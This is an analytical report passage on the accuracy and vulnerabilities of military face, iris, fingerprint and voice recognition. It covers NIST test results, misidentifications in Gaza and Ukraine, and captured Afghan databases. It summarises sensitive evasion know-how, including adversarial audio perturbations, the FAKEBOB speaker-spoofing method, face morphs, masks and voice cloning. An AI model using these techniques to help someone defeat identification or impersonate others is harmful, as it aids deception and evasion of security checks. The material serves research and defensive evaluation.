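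The system's owner chooses the threshold, and any choice allows two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples from one person that fall below it. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches.

Newer algorithms make fewer false matches and fewer missed matches. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) showed two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. One gave the photographs a score so low that 48% of pairs of different people would have scored at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

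Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks a face against a single record, as when a visitor shows an identity card at the gate of a base and the system compares her face with the record for that card. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares a face with every record in a database or watch list, without the person claiming an identity. An intruder at the gate needs a false match, while a wanted man walking past a watch-list camera needs only a false non-match, which is usually easier to cause because any sufficiently bad picture of him will do.

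One-to-many search also multiplies the chances of a false match. If a system compares a passer-by with N records, and each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match (FMR), the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

A system with a false match rate of one in a million and a watch list of 1,000 people would flag 0.1% of passers-by who are not on the list. If the list grew to 12 million records and the threshold stayed the same, the system would flag practically everyone. Keeping false alerts at 0.1% would then require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. These figures are approximate because some algorithms adjust their scores to the other records in the database.

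Analysts investigating a photograph often set no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the best eight, and a person decides whether any matches. As Grother points out, the algorithm's false alarm rate is then 100%, because it returns candidates even when the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

### Searching a crowd

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a checkpoint camera and five of them are on a watch list. The recognition system flags 80% of the people on the list and 0.1% of everyone else, which means four listed people and about 10 others. If soldiers stop everyone the system flags, only four of the roughly 14 people they stop will be on the list.

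The other rows of the table change the invented rates to show the effect of the threshold, disguises and poor pictures.

| Situation | Listed people found | Others flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 0.01% | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Listed people wear disguises | 40% | 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 17% |
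| Poor pictures | 80% | 1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |

On a day when no listed person passes, every alert is false.

Soldiers can check an alert by comparing the two photographs themselves, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Grother judges algorithms to be far better than people at matching strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained, short of time or looking at an unfamiliar population. Soldiers at many checkpoints work under these conditions. They also see the hardest cases, because the unlisted people the software flags are those who look most like someone on the list. People do better with faces they know well, and they can sometimes rule out a match by finding a small feature in only one of the pictures.

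False alerts are also more common for some groups than others. In one of Grother's examples, the testers set a threshold meant to give false alerts in one in 500 searches. The actual rate was about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men and one in 16 for East Asian women. At those rates, 10,000 people not on the watchlist would trigger about 8 false alerts if they were all Eastern European men and 625 if they were all East Asian women. An army that sets its threshold using its own population may therefore get many more false alerts abroad than it expects.

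An opponent could add false alerts deliberately, much as decoys add false detections of launchers. Some of the test photographs in NIST (2021) contained faces on T-shirts, in tattoos and in photographs on a wall behind the person, though the people photographed were not trying to confuse anyone. A crowd wearing a wanted man's portrait might produce many alerts. Soldiers would see the cause at once, but they might then have to switch off alerts for that man.

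### Accuracy in NIST's search tests

Developers send compiled software to NIST, which runs it on images the developers have never seen. NIST reports the miss rate, which is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to find them, and the share of searches for unenrolled people that produce a false alert.

The largest face search test uses a database of 12 million people photographed by police. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in this test. The company also claimed that the algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors than its 2025 version in a test on visa and border photographs, but it gave no absolute error rates. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) gives a rough idea of how low the rates already were, reporting that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people.

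Iris and fingerprint searches can be similarly accurate. The iris figures below, which NIST reported in May 2026, are for one developer's algorithm tested on a database of 500,000 people. The fingerprint figures come from a test that NIST relaunched in 2025, using 1.6 million index-finger images. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports the result for Tech5, and its *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports the result for IDEMIA.

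| Search | False alert rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both irises | 1% | 0.51% |
| Both irises | 0.1% | 0.61% |
| One iris | 1% | 1.2% |
| One iris | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Index fingers, Tech5 | 0.1% or lower | 0.1% |
| Index fingers, IDEMIA | 0.1% or lower | 0.03% |

A soldier with a handheld scanner may get a good image of only one eye. Reducing false alerts tenfold raises the miss rate from 1.2% to 11.3% when the system has one iris to match, but hardly changes it when the system has both.

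Latent fingerprints, the marks people leave on surfaces such as a weapon, are harder to search with because they are often smudged or incomplete. In early 2026 the developer ROC reported that the right person came first in 98.2% of searches in NIST's test, and another developer, Innovatrics, reported 98.6%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia emphasizes speed advantage in latest NIST ELFT fingerprint evaluation* (2026).

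Old photographs cause more misses. Grother reports that Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm, tested on a database of 1.6 million travellers, missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had enrolled ten years earlier as young teenagers. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. A watch list of young fighters that relies on childhood photographs would therefore have a much higher miss rate than the headline figures.

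Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate. He adds exceptions, including twins and attacks. Travellers and people under arrest usually have to face the camera, but an opponent can turn away from it, cover part of his face or stay at a distance.

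### Recognition at long range and from above

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the BRIAR programme. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), the programme aims to recognise people from more than 300 metres away, through turbulent air, or from towers and drones at downward angles of more than 20 degrees.

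IARPA's contractors had to collect new data. *FarSight* (2023) reports that the first two collections held over 350,000 images and 1,300 hours of outdoor video of 1,055 people by 2023. The test protocol used 411 of these people for training and the other 644 for testing, so a system could not succeed by memorising the people it had trained on.

The tests separate videos with a usable face from those without one, and in 2023 a face counted as usable if the head was at least 20 pixels high. A head about 24 centimetres high therefore needs an image with 1.2 centimetres per pixel or finer. At the 2.4 centimetres per pixel estimated earlier for RAND's drone, a head would be 10 pixels high. A longer lens can make up the difference, but it also magnifies blur from moving air and camera shake. A satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels can't show a face.

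When the face is too small or hidden, a system has to rely on body shape and gait, the way a person walks. FarSight combines both with the face. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) tested a later version of FarSight on all five of the programme's data collections. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the later version accepted 34.1 percentage points more of the genuine pairs than the earlier system did. The developers also submitted it to NIST's 2025 test of faces in video, an outside check on the face component.

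That is a large improvement, but a false match rate of one in 1,000 is suitable only for one-to-one comparison or a very short list. By the formula above, a system with that rate would flag 63% of unlisted passers-by if the watch list held 1,000 people. A crowd search would need a threshold strict enough to make the false match rate about 1,000 times lower, and many more genuine matches would then fail. *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* (2024) also used a rate of one in 1,000 to compare methods on BRIAR's low-quality videos.

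Poor images cause false matches too. In one comparison Grother showed, a picture of 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score against a larger picture of a different person, because the network was not built for such an input. False matches also became more frequent as people turned their heads to the side. He recommends keeping such pictures out of the system. An operator who followed this advice with a reconnaissance drone would have to discard much of what it recorded.

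An opponent could alter their gait and apparent body shape with loose clothing, a heavy load or a deliberate limp. BRIAR's designers anticipated some of this by filming people in different clothes. But the BRIAR evaluations test recognition under difficult viewing conditions, rather than against people trying to defeat the system, so they can't show how well such tricks work.

### Disguises and presentation attacks

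Ordinary disguises have become less effective against face recognition. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searched with later photographs. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked his portrait first, with a high score, when he was wearing sunglasses or had turned his head 60 degrees. In the 2026 version of the experiment, the algorithms identified him even in full profile. The experiment used only one man's photographs, and a few of them still defeated most of the algorithms. An attacker could also use the gradient methods described earlier to compute a pattern that lowers the score, and wear it.

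In a presentation attack, an attacker shows the sensor an artefact such as a mask, a photograph or an artificial fingerprint. The attacker may want to impersonate an authorised person, which requires a high match score, or to avoid matching their own record, which requires a low one. An impersonator needs a sample of the victim's face, fingerprint or iris. Face images are easy to get from social media or by photographing the victim in public. Fingerprints are harder to get because they require a latent mark or a very sharp close-up. Irises are harder still, because capturing the texture of brown eyes requires near-infrared light.

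NIST's public test of defences against these attacks dates from September 2023. Ngan, Grother and Hom's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* tested software that looks for signs of an attack in an ordinary image. This "passive" method needs no special sensor and doesn't require the person to blink or turn. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the test covered 82 algorithms. The nine types of attack tested ranged from holding up a photograph to wearing a realistic mask of somebody else.

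Some algorithms caught two or three types of attack well, but none caught all of them, according to NIST's announcement. A system that reliably rejects photographs may therefore still accept a mask. Combining the output of four algorithms worked better than using any one alone. These results don't apply directly to sensors that measure depth or heat, which NIST did not test, or to software released since.

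IARPA's Odin programme, which began funding teams in 2017, worked on the same problem for faces, fingerprints and irises. One of its published results, *Fingerprint Spoof Detector Generalization* (2019), by Chugh and Jain of Michigan State University, tested a detector on artificial fingerprints made from materials it had not seen in training. The detector caught 75.24% of them while wrongly flagging 0.2% of real fingers. Adding synthetic training images that imitated a wider range of materials raised the detection rate to 91.78%, so about one in 12 still got past. These are the developers' own tests on about 10,000 images, and they are now several years old.

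An attacker who can send a digital image directly into the system in place of the camera's output does not need a mask or printed photograph. Grother treats this injection attack separately, because the defence is to make sure that the image comes from a trusted camera. The attack requires access to the device or network. The army controls both at a military checkpoint, but a person who enrols with his own phone controls the camera.

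### Morphs on genuine passports

A face morph is a blend of two faces. In the usual scenario, an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport using a morph of himself and a wanted man. Because the picture looks enough like the applicant, the passport office issues a genuine document, which both men can then use. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that people with little skill can make morphs using phone apps and free software. Morphing works best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and appearance. Touching up the picture, then printing and scanning it, can remove visible traces of the blending.

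Better face recognition has not solved the problem of morphs. A morph resembles both of the people whose faces it blends, and a system designed to tolerate ageing and changes in lighting will also tolerate some of the difference between the morph and each person. At a workshop in May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST showed that leading developers had greatly reduced their miss rates over seven years while their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both contributors when the false match rate is one in 10,000.

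Separate software can look for morphs in two ways. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph for signs such as traces around the iris or nostrils. In results that NIST published in 2025, such detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had been trained on, but well below 40% of those made with unfamiliar software, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a live picture taken at the border. It caught 72% to 90% of morphs, and its results varied less between kinds of morph because it can use differences between the two faces instead of traces left by a particular program.

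In May 2026 Ngan was still saying that one of the leading differential detectors caught about 72% of morphs, at one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs. If 10 of the 100,000 travellers passing through an airport used morphs, the detector would flag about seven of them, along with about 1,000 innocent people. She suggested that agencies start by running such software in the background and investigating the flagged cases later. That would help them estimate how common morphs are, which nobody knows. Border officers found the known cases by traditional methods.

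Ngan and Grother say that agencies can significantly reduce the threat from morphs by taking the photograph themselves. An agency that can't can search its existing records when someone renews a passport, since a morph may produce high scores for two different people. Checking a fingerprint or iris as well as the face would also help, because the morph affects only the face. NIST also hopes that if developers learn to distinguish identical twins, their software will also reject morphs.

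### Watch lists and captured records

Someone who can edit a watch list can subvert face recognition without a mask or a morph. He can delete a record, replace its photograph with somebody else's, or add an innocent person. The algorithm still works correctly but gives wrong answers because the list is wrong. Replacing a photograph is particularly damaging, because the wanted man passes unnoticed while soldiers stop the person in the picture.

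Clerical mistakes have similar effects. In NIST's collection of 12 million police photographs, Grother found that some high match scores between supposedly different people occurred because one person was enrolled under two identities. Errors are probably more common in wartime because records may come from informants, captured documents and hurried enrolments in the field. An army can limit deliberate changes by logging every edit and requiring two people to approve it, but this doesn't correct a record that was wrong from the start.

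An opponent who captures a biometric database can use it for his own searches. The more accurate the system is, the more useful it is to him, and people can't replace their fingerprints as they would a stolen password. US forces in Afghanistan used handheld devices called HIIDE to record irises, fingerprints and faces and check them against central databases. The Taliban seized some of these devices during their advance in August 2021, according to a US special operations official and three former military personnel quoted in The Intercept's *The Taliban Have Seized U.S. Military Biometrics Devices* (2021). It was unclear how much data the Taliban could access with them.

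The Afghan government's own records may have been the greater danger. *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* (Guo and Noori, MIT Technology Review, 2021) describes a personnel and pay system with about half a million records of soldiers and police officers. The system was meant to stop commanders from claiming wages for soldiers who didn't exist. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit, and an identity number that linked it to a biometric profile. Someone with these records could probably find a former soldier's family without face recognition.

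A Pentagon spokesman told the magazine that the United States had taken prudent steps to keep sensitive data from the Taliban and that the data were not at risk of misuse, but he gave no details. His assurance is hard to apply to databases that the Afghan government ran, and at least one US device was later sold with data still on it. In 2022 German security researchers bought several used military scanners on eBay. One of them, which cost $68, contained names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq, the New York Times reported in *For Sale on eBay: A Military Database of Fingerprints and Iris Scans* (2022). The Pentagon said it could not confirm that the data were authentic and asked for the return of any such device.

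Encryption and remote deletion would protect a lost scanner if they had been set up. They give less protection when a government collapses and its opponent takes over the offices, the computers and possibly the staff who know the passwords. Storing fewer details and deleting old records are the only measures that still work in that case.

### Face search in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry adopted Clearview AI's facial recognition software in March 2022, and the company provided it free of charge. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Reuters that the database of about 10 billion images included more than 2 billion from VKontakte, a Russian social network. Russian soldiers were therefore unusually likely to appear in it. Ton-That suggested using the software to detect infiltrators at checkpoints, reunite refugees with their families and identify the dead.

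Identifying the dead became the best-known use of face recognition in the Ukraine war. In the first 50 days, Ukrainian officials ran more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers, and volunteers used the results to tell the families of 582 men that the men had died, according to *Ukraine is scanning faces of dead Russians, then contacting the mothers* (Harwell, 2022), in the Washington Post. Nobody has published how many of the identifications were wrong.

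Some errors can be expected. Grother lists injury and very poor image quality among the conditions under which leading algorithms still fail. He also shows how a Clearview operator whose first search returns nothing can lower the threshold and get two weaker candidates to investigate as leads. This is reasonable if the operator then finds other evidence of identity, such as a uniform, documents or a friend's confirmation. Without such evidence, the wrong family could receive a photograph of a dead man.

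Albert Fox Cahn, head of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York, warned that false matches at checkpoints or in battle could lead to civilian deaths. Ton-That replied that nobody should rely on the software alone to identify people and that he did not want it used in breach of the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, defended the contacts with families as a courtesy to the soldiers' mothers, and neither he nor Ton-That gave an error rate in their replies.

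### Face recognition in Gaza

The best-documented misidentifications come from Gaza. In *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), the New York Times reporter Sheera Frenkel describes a programme that Israeli military intelligence began after the Hamas attack of October 2023, at first to look for hostages. The programme used Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight. Soldiers had a list of people wanted for links to Hamas and set up checkpoints with cameras on the roads Palestinians used to flee south.

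Intelligence officers told Frenkel that Corsight's software had trouble when footage was grainy or faces were partly hidden. One said the system had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. In November 2023, soldiers called the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha out of the crowd as he walked through a checkpoint with his family. Israeli officers said the system had matched him to a wanted list. Abu Toha says the soldiers beat and interrogated him over two days, then returned him to Gaza and told him his detention had been a mistake.

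His case shows how hard it is to assign blame from outside. The software may have matched his face to somebody else's photograph, or correctly recognised him from a record that should not have been on the list. Correcting the threshold would help with a false match but not with a bad record. Frenkel's sources give no figures for searches or false alerts, so the error rate is unknown.

The Israeli military would not comment on its activities in Gaza, but said that it carries out necessary security and intelligence operations while making significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people. Google said that Photos is a free product that groups similar faces and does not identify unknown people. This is accurate, but an officer who labels one picture with a wanted man's name can use the grouping to look for him in other pictures.

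## Speaker recognition and transcription of intercepted speech

A voice can identify a person much as a face can, and anyone who speaks over a radio or telephone exposes their voice to eavesdroppers. Speaker recognition software compares an intercepted voice with stored ones to identify the speaker, and transcription software turns the words into text. An opponent who expects to be overheard can try to defeat either kind of software, but the intended listener must still be able to understand him.

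Encryption usually protects a speaker better than attacks on speaker recognition or transcription do, because it hides the content from people as well as machines. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of RAND's tests for that reason. The attacks below therefore matter mainly for calls and radio traffic that an opponent can't or doesn't encrypt.

### From a radio signal to a voice template or a transcript

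A receiver converts the radio signal into sound and records its level thousands of times a second. Telephone recordings typically have 8,000 of these samples per second, while many speech models are designed for 16,000. Software then cuts the recording into short frames and measures how much energy each contains at different frequencies.

A speaker recognition network combines the frames into one voice template, much like the face templates described earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, describe how a system then searches a list of known speakers:

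D(x) = the speaker i with the highest score S(x)ᵢ, if that score is at least θ; otherwise "reject"

Here x is the recording and θ is the threshold. A wanted man escapes identification if his score falls below θ or if someone else on the list scores higher.

A transcription network keeps the frames in order. For each frame, it assigns a probability to each letter, a space and a blank symbol. Software chooses a likely sequence, merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb".

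Transcription networks have to ignore the differences between voices that speaker recognition networks use to identify a person, whatever that person says. Chen and colleagues concluded that an attack designed for one task may fail against the other, which matters for interpreting RAND's results.

### Accuracy on telephone calls and video

Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, and its 2024 evaluation was still the most recent in early 2026, according to a flyer for the speaker recognition conference Odyssey 2026 (2026).

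The evaluation used telephone conversations and sound from videos, and included comparisons between the two (NIST, 2024). The speakers spoke Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams took part. The table shows results that one of them, a joint team from Johns Hopkins University and MIT, calculated after improving its system (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*).

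| Recordings compared | Equal error rate, NIST's training data only | Equal error rate, with extra training data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.85% | 3.37% |
| Both from the same kind of source | 4.68% | 2.98% |
| One telephone call, one video | 6.51% | 3.77% |
| Same language | 5.37% | 3.16% |
| Different languages | 5.83% | 3.59% |

The extra data roughly doubled the number of training speakers, to 14,903, and included telephone calls by about 400 speakers of Tunisian Arabic. An intelligence service that lacks recordings in its opponent's language would probably get results closer to those in the middle column. Even for those results, the team had adjusted its system using 20 speakers from the same collection as the test.

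A change of source reduced performance more than a change of language. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, describe the loss from a change of language as significant and attribute it to the field's reliance on English. The Johns Hopkins and MIT system may have lost less performance because the team had trained and adjusted it on the languages in the test.

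These error rates are much higher than those on VoxCeleb, a popular test set of voices from online videos. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one publicly available network design had an error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb's standard test and 8.06% on the NIST recordings. The NIST test was harder partly because some clips lasted only about five seconds. Intercepted radio traffic can also be short and noisy, so a VoxCeleb score is weak evidence of how well a system would work on it.

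Suppose a service uses speaker recognition software to search 10,000 intercepted calls for one man, who made 10 of them. At an equal error rate of 3.37%, the software would find nine or ten of his calls and wrongly flag about 337 calls by other people.

### Computing a sound that changes the transcript

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, looked for the quietest sound that, added to a recording, makes a transcription model output a text of the attacker's choice. They attacked DeepSpeech, an openly available model that reads 50 frames per second:

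minimise over δ: |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with δ no louder than τ

In this formula, x is the original recording, δ is the added sound and t is the chosen text. The loss ℓ falls as the model gives t a higher probability, summed over every sequence of symbols that reduces to t. The constant c sets how much producing the text matters relative to keeping δ quiet. Each time the software finds a solution, it lowers the loudness limit τ and continues from there, until it can find no quieter solution.

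Carlini and Wagner tried to make a speech-to-text model transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong texts, and succeeded every time. The added sound averaged 31 decibels below the speech, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech's. Making the model output nothing at all was easier and required a sound more than 45 decibels below the speech. This second attack is more useful to someone who wants to keep a conversation out of a searchable archive.

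The attacker needed the complete model to trace the gradient from the text back through the network and the frequency measurements to each sample of sound. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step of the fast gradient sign method could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen text, because audio models were too non-linear. They did not test whether their sounds also worked on other models.

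The sounds stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone, and even faint random noise could cancel their effect. By averaging over many random disturbances, as Athalye and colleagues had done for the turtle, the two researchers made versions that survived noise. The added sound was about 10 decibels louder in these versions, and about 15 decibels louder in versions that survived MP3 compression. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that another 2018 attack, CommanderSong, worked through the air, but that its developers had tested it only on music.

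A person whose calls are being intercepted could have their radio or phone add the computed sound digitally before transmission. This would avoid the loudspeaker and room distortion that the attacker faced in these experiments. The sound would still have to remain effective despite the radio's compression and any noise the eavesdropper's receiver picks up.

In a digital test, RAND researchers altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", with no audible difference. When they later transmitted clips with a small software-controlled radio, the received sound contained too much static for software to transcribe either altered or unaltered clips. The radio trial therefore doesn't show whether the attack would work over a clearer channel.

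### RAND's Mandarin test

In RAND's main audio experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an openly available speaker-identification network Mandarin recordings of 100 people from a public collection. They chose Chinese because such systems tend to perform worse on it than on English. They then altered the recordings in four ways.

| Alteration | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
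| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Zhang and colleagues' test shows that an opponent can considerably impair the speaker-identification network without computing an attack. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that simple distortion works better than a computed attack, even for an attacker who knows everything about the model. They computed the attack against a transcription model, not the network that identified the speakers, so the fall from 82% to 70% was a side effect. The computation also kept the added sound as quiet as possible, while static and a lower sampling rate changed the whole recording.

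Zhang and colleagues report that cutting the sampling rate by only 10% seriously reduced accuracy, even though the change was inaudible. This is surprising because a recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so cutting 16,000 samples per second by 10% only lowers the upper limit from 8,000 to 7,200 hertz. Most of what distinguishes one voice from another lies well below that. The damage would be easier to explain if the network had processed the altered clips as though they still had the original rate. Every frequency would then shift by about a tenth, including the resonances of the throat and mouth, and the clip would resemble another person's voice. However, a careful listener might notice such a shift, so this explanation does not fully fit RAND's description.

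Crude distortion is easier to detect than a computed attack. Zhang and colleagues reduced each clip to two numbers that captured much of the variation among the clips. When plotted, the quiet, noisy and low-rate clips formed separate groups, while the computed clips were much harder to tell from untouched ones. A service with a large archive of ordinary signals could use this method to flag suspicious recordings. Many of the flagged recordings would not be attacks, because bad equipment and weather also cause static, but a person could listen to them and would often understand them easily.

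Zhang and colleagues suggest training the network on many sampling rates, combining several networks trained on different rates, or reducing every signal to the lowest rate before analysis. The Barahona study gives some support to the first suggestion. A network trained only on telephone-quality sound, at 8,000 samples per second, had an equal error rate of 2.42% on VoxCeleb. Training on both telephone-quality and full-quality versions lowered this to 1.65%, while the error rate on NIST's recordings stayed at about 7.5%.

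Varied training does not always help. The Johns Hopkins and MIT team saw no significant difference between networks trained with and without simulated telephone compression, perhaps because their training data already contained many real calls. Neither team tested deliberate distortion, and an opponent could choose a kind that the developers had not included in the training data.

### FAKEBOB

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could fool speaker recognition without seeing inside the model, using only the scores the system returns. In their method, FAKEBOB, the attacker estimates the gradient by adding many small random sounds to a recording and measuring how each one changes the score. The attacker must also estimate the hidden threshold, θ, because the attack fails if the score stays below it. The attacker then alters the recording in small steps, as in projected gradient descent.

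The FAKEBOB attack was designed to make a speaker recognition system accept one person's voice as another's while human listeners still heard the original speaker. It succeeded in 99% of attempts against three open-source systems and in every attempt against a commercial one, Talentedsoft, where it needed fewer than 2,500 queries on average. Recordings crafted to fool one system also fooled another in 34% to 68% of attempts, but they failed against Microsoft Azure's speaker verification. Four defences borrowed from speech transcription had little effect on the attack.

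Chen and colleagues' attack also worked through a loudspeaker and microphone, with a success rate of 70% to 100% according to RAND. But RAND notes that researchers typically run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Each recording took several minutes to compute, according to *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), so the method could not have altered a live conversation.

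An opponent can't send 2,500 trial recordings to an intelligence agency's system and read the scores, so he would have to develop the attack on his own system and rely on it transferring. The transfer rates date from 2019 and are mostly for designs that researchers have since replaced. However, FAKEBOB had to imitate a particular person, and avoiding a match is probably easier, as it is with faces.

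### Disguising a voice

Newer voice anonymisation software can replace a speaker's voice instead of degrading the recording. It keeps the words and the emotion but changes the features that identify the speaker. Its developers mostly want to protect privacy, but it would work equally well to hide a commander's identity on an intercepted line. It would serve him better than static because the person he is calling would hear him clearly.

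*The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) sets out a public test of systems that disguise a speaker's voice. The "attacker" in the test tries to identify the speaker, as an intelligence service would. For 2026 the organisers gave the attacker a stronger recognition model, trained on large amounts of converted and anonymised speech, and extended the test to several languages. A disguise that defeats an ordinary speaker recognition system may fail against one trained on disguised voices. An intelligence service could train its own system this way if it could obtain or imitate its opponent's software.

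### Cloned voices

Voice cloning aims instead to cause a false match. Software trained on recordings of a person produces new speech in that person's voice. An opponent could transmit a commander's cloned voice from an empty building to make eavesdroppers think he is there, or use it to give false orders in a call meant to be intercepted. Unlike a FAKEBOB recording, a good clone also sounds like the person to human listeners, so an analyst who listens to the call may confirm the false match.

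ASVspoof, now in its fifth edition, is the main public test of software that detects artificial speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of speech from far more speakers and recording conditions than earlier editions. Contributors made the fake speech and tested it on stand-in detectors. Some of the fakes also included computed adversarial changes for the first time. The attacks severely worsened the performance of the organisers' baseline detectors, but the competing teams' detectors did substantially better.

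Published error rates on this collection have since fallen, but they vary widely:

| Detector | Equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| Reality Defender, 2024 challenge entry | 5.5% |
| Research detector, 2026 | 3.60% |
| Hiya | 0.79% |
| Whispeak V2 | 0.71% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 0.45% |
| Modulate VELMA-2 | 0.38% |

The research detector comes from *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026). The other figures appear in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by a company that sells a competing product and claims an even lower error rate for it. The paper takes the four lowest figures in the table from a leaderboard run by academics. Companies' products may still do worse on voices from unfamiliar software, because the collection has been public for some time and companies may train on data that the challenge did not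 allow.

The research detector's error rate also varied widely between kinds of fake, from 0.48% for the easiest of 16 attacks to 7.74% for the hardest. Compression made less difference, with error rates between 2.88% and 4.48% across the transmission formats tested. An opponent can choose which cloning software to use, so the figure for the hardest attack is a better guide to the risk than the average. Results depend heavily on the choice of test, and the same detector's error rate was only 0.03% on another collection, SpoofCeleb.

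Voice-cloning software has also changed since ASVspoof 5. *VoxENES 2026* (2026), a benchmark of how well detectors handle newer speech generators, cites Chroma 1.0, a 2026 system that converses in real time in a cloned voice. An opponent with such a system would not have to script a call in advance.

A service would need to run a detector for cloned speech alongside its speaker recognition system, since a clone can pass the voice comparison. Combining the two is difficult. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) compares systems on an error score that covers both recognition and detection, where lower is better. A simple combination of one recogniser and one detector scored 0.196, while the best challenge entry, which combined 12 systems, scored 0.0756. Running 12 systems on every intercepted call could take a lot of computing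 power, though a service could reserve them for calls that match someone on its watch list.

False alarms would still be a problem. Suppose a service checks 10,000 genuine recordings and five clones with a detector whose error rate is 0.38%. The detector would probably catch all five clones but also flag about 38 genuine recordings. Analysts who dismissed every flagged recording would lose real intelligence, so they would need other evidence, such as where the signal came from.

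### What is known about intelligence use

Research on speaker recognition has links to defence. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, helped build the Johns Hopkins and MIT system, and the US government has unlimited rights to the work. The languages and short, noisy recordings that NIST chose also suit intelligence needs. These links don't show whether any agency uses these systems or what error rates it would accept before acting on a match.

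RAND's study does not settle the question either. Its interception system was hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that US forces would use capabilities already available to the public. They also limited the study to communications, partly to keep the report unclassified. The earlier example of Primer's software being used on Russian radio traffic rests on a company's account of transcription and translation, which does not establish that anyone matched the speakers' voices against a list.

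The reporting on Israel's checkpoints in Gaza likewise concerns face recognition, so it isn't evidence that Israeli intelligence identifies people by voice or that a voice match has led to an arrest or a strike. If a service does use voice matching in this way, outsiders would find its errors even harder to trace than face recognition errors. Mosab Abu Toha knew that he had walked past a camera, but a person whose voice resembles a wanted man's might never learn that software had compared the two.

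## Translation, triage and summarising of text

Intelligence agencies collect far more text than their analysts can read, including call transcripts, private messages, captured documents and news articles. Language models translate this text, select which items an analyst should see first (triage), extract names and places, and write summaries. Misleading an object detector requires changing how something looks or what a sensor records, but an opponent may only have to write something to mislead a text system, because his own side writes much of the text it processes.

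### Systems in use

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has speaker identification and translation software that covers more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. Analysts use it to reduce millions of intercepts to the fraction that matters. Translation quality probably varies widely, because some languages have much less text to train on. The agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

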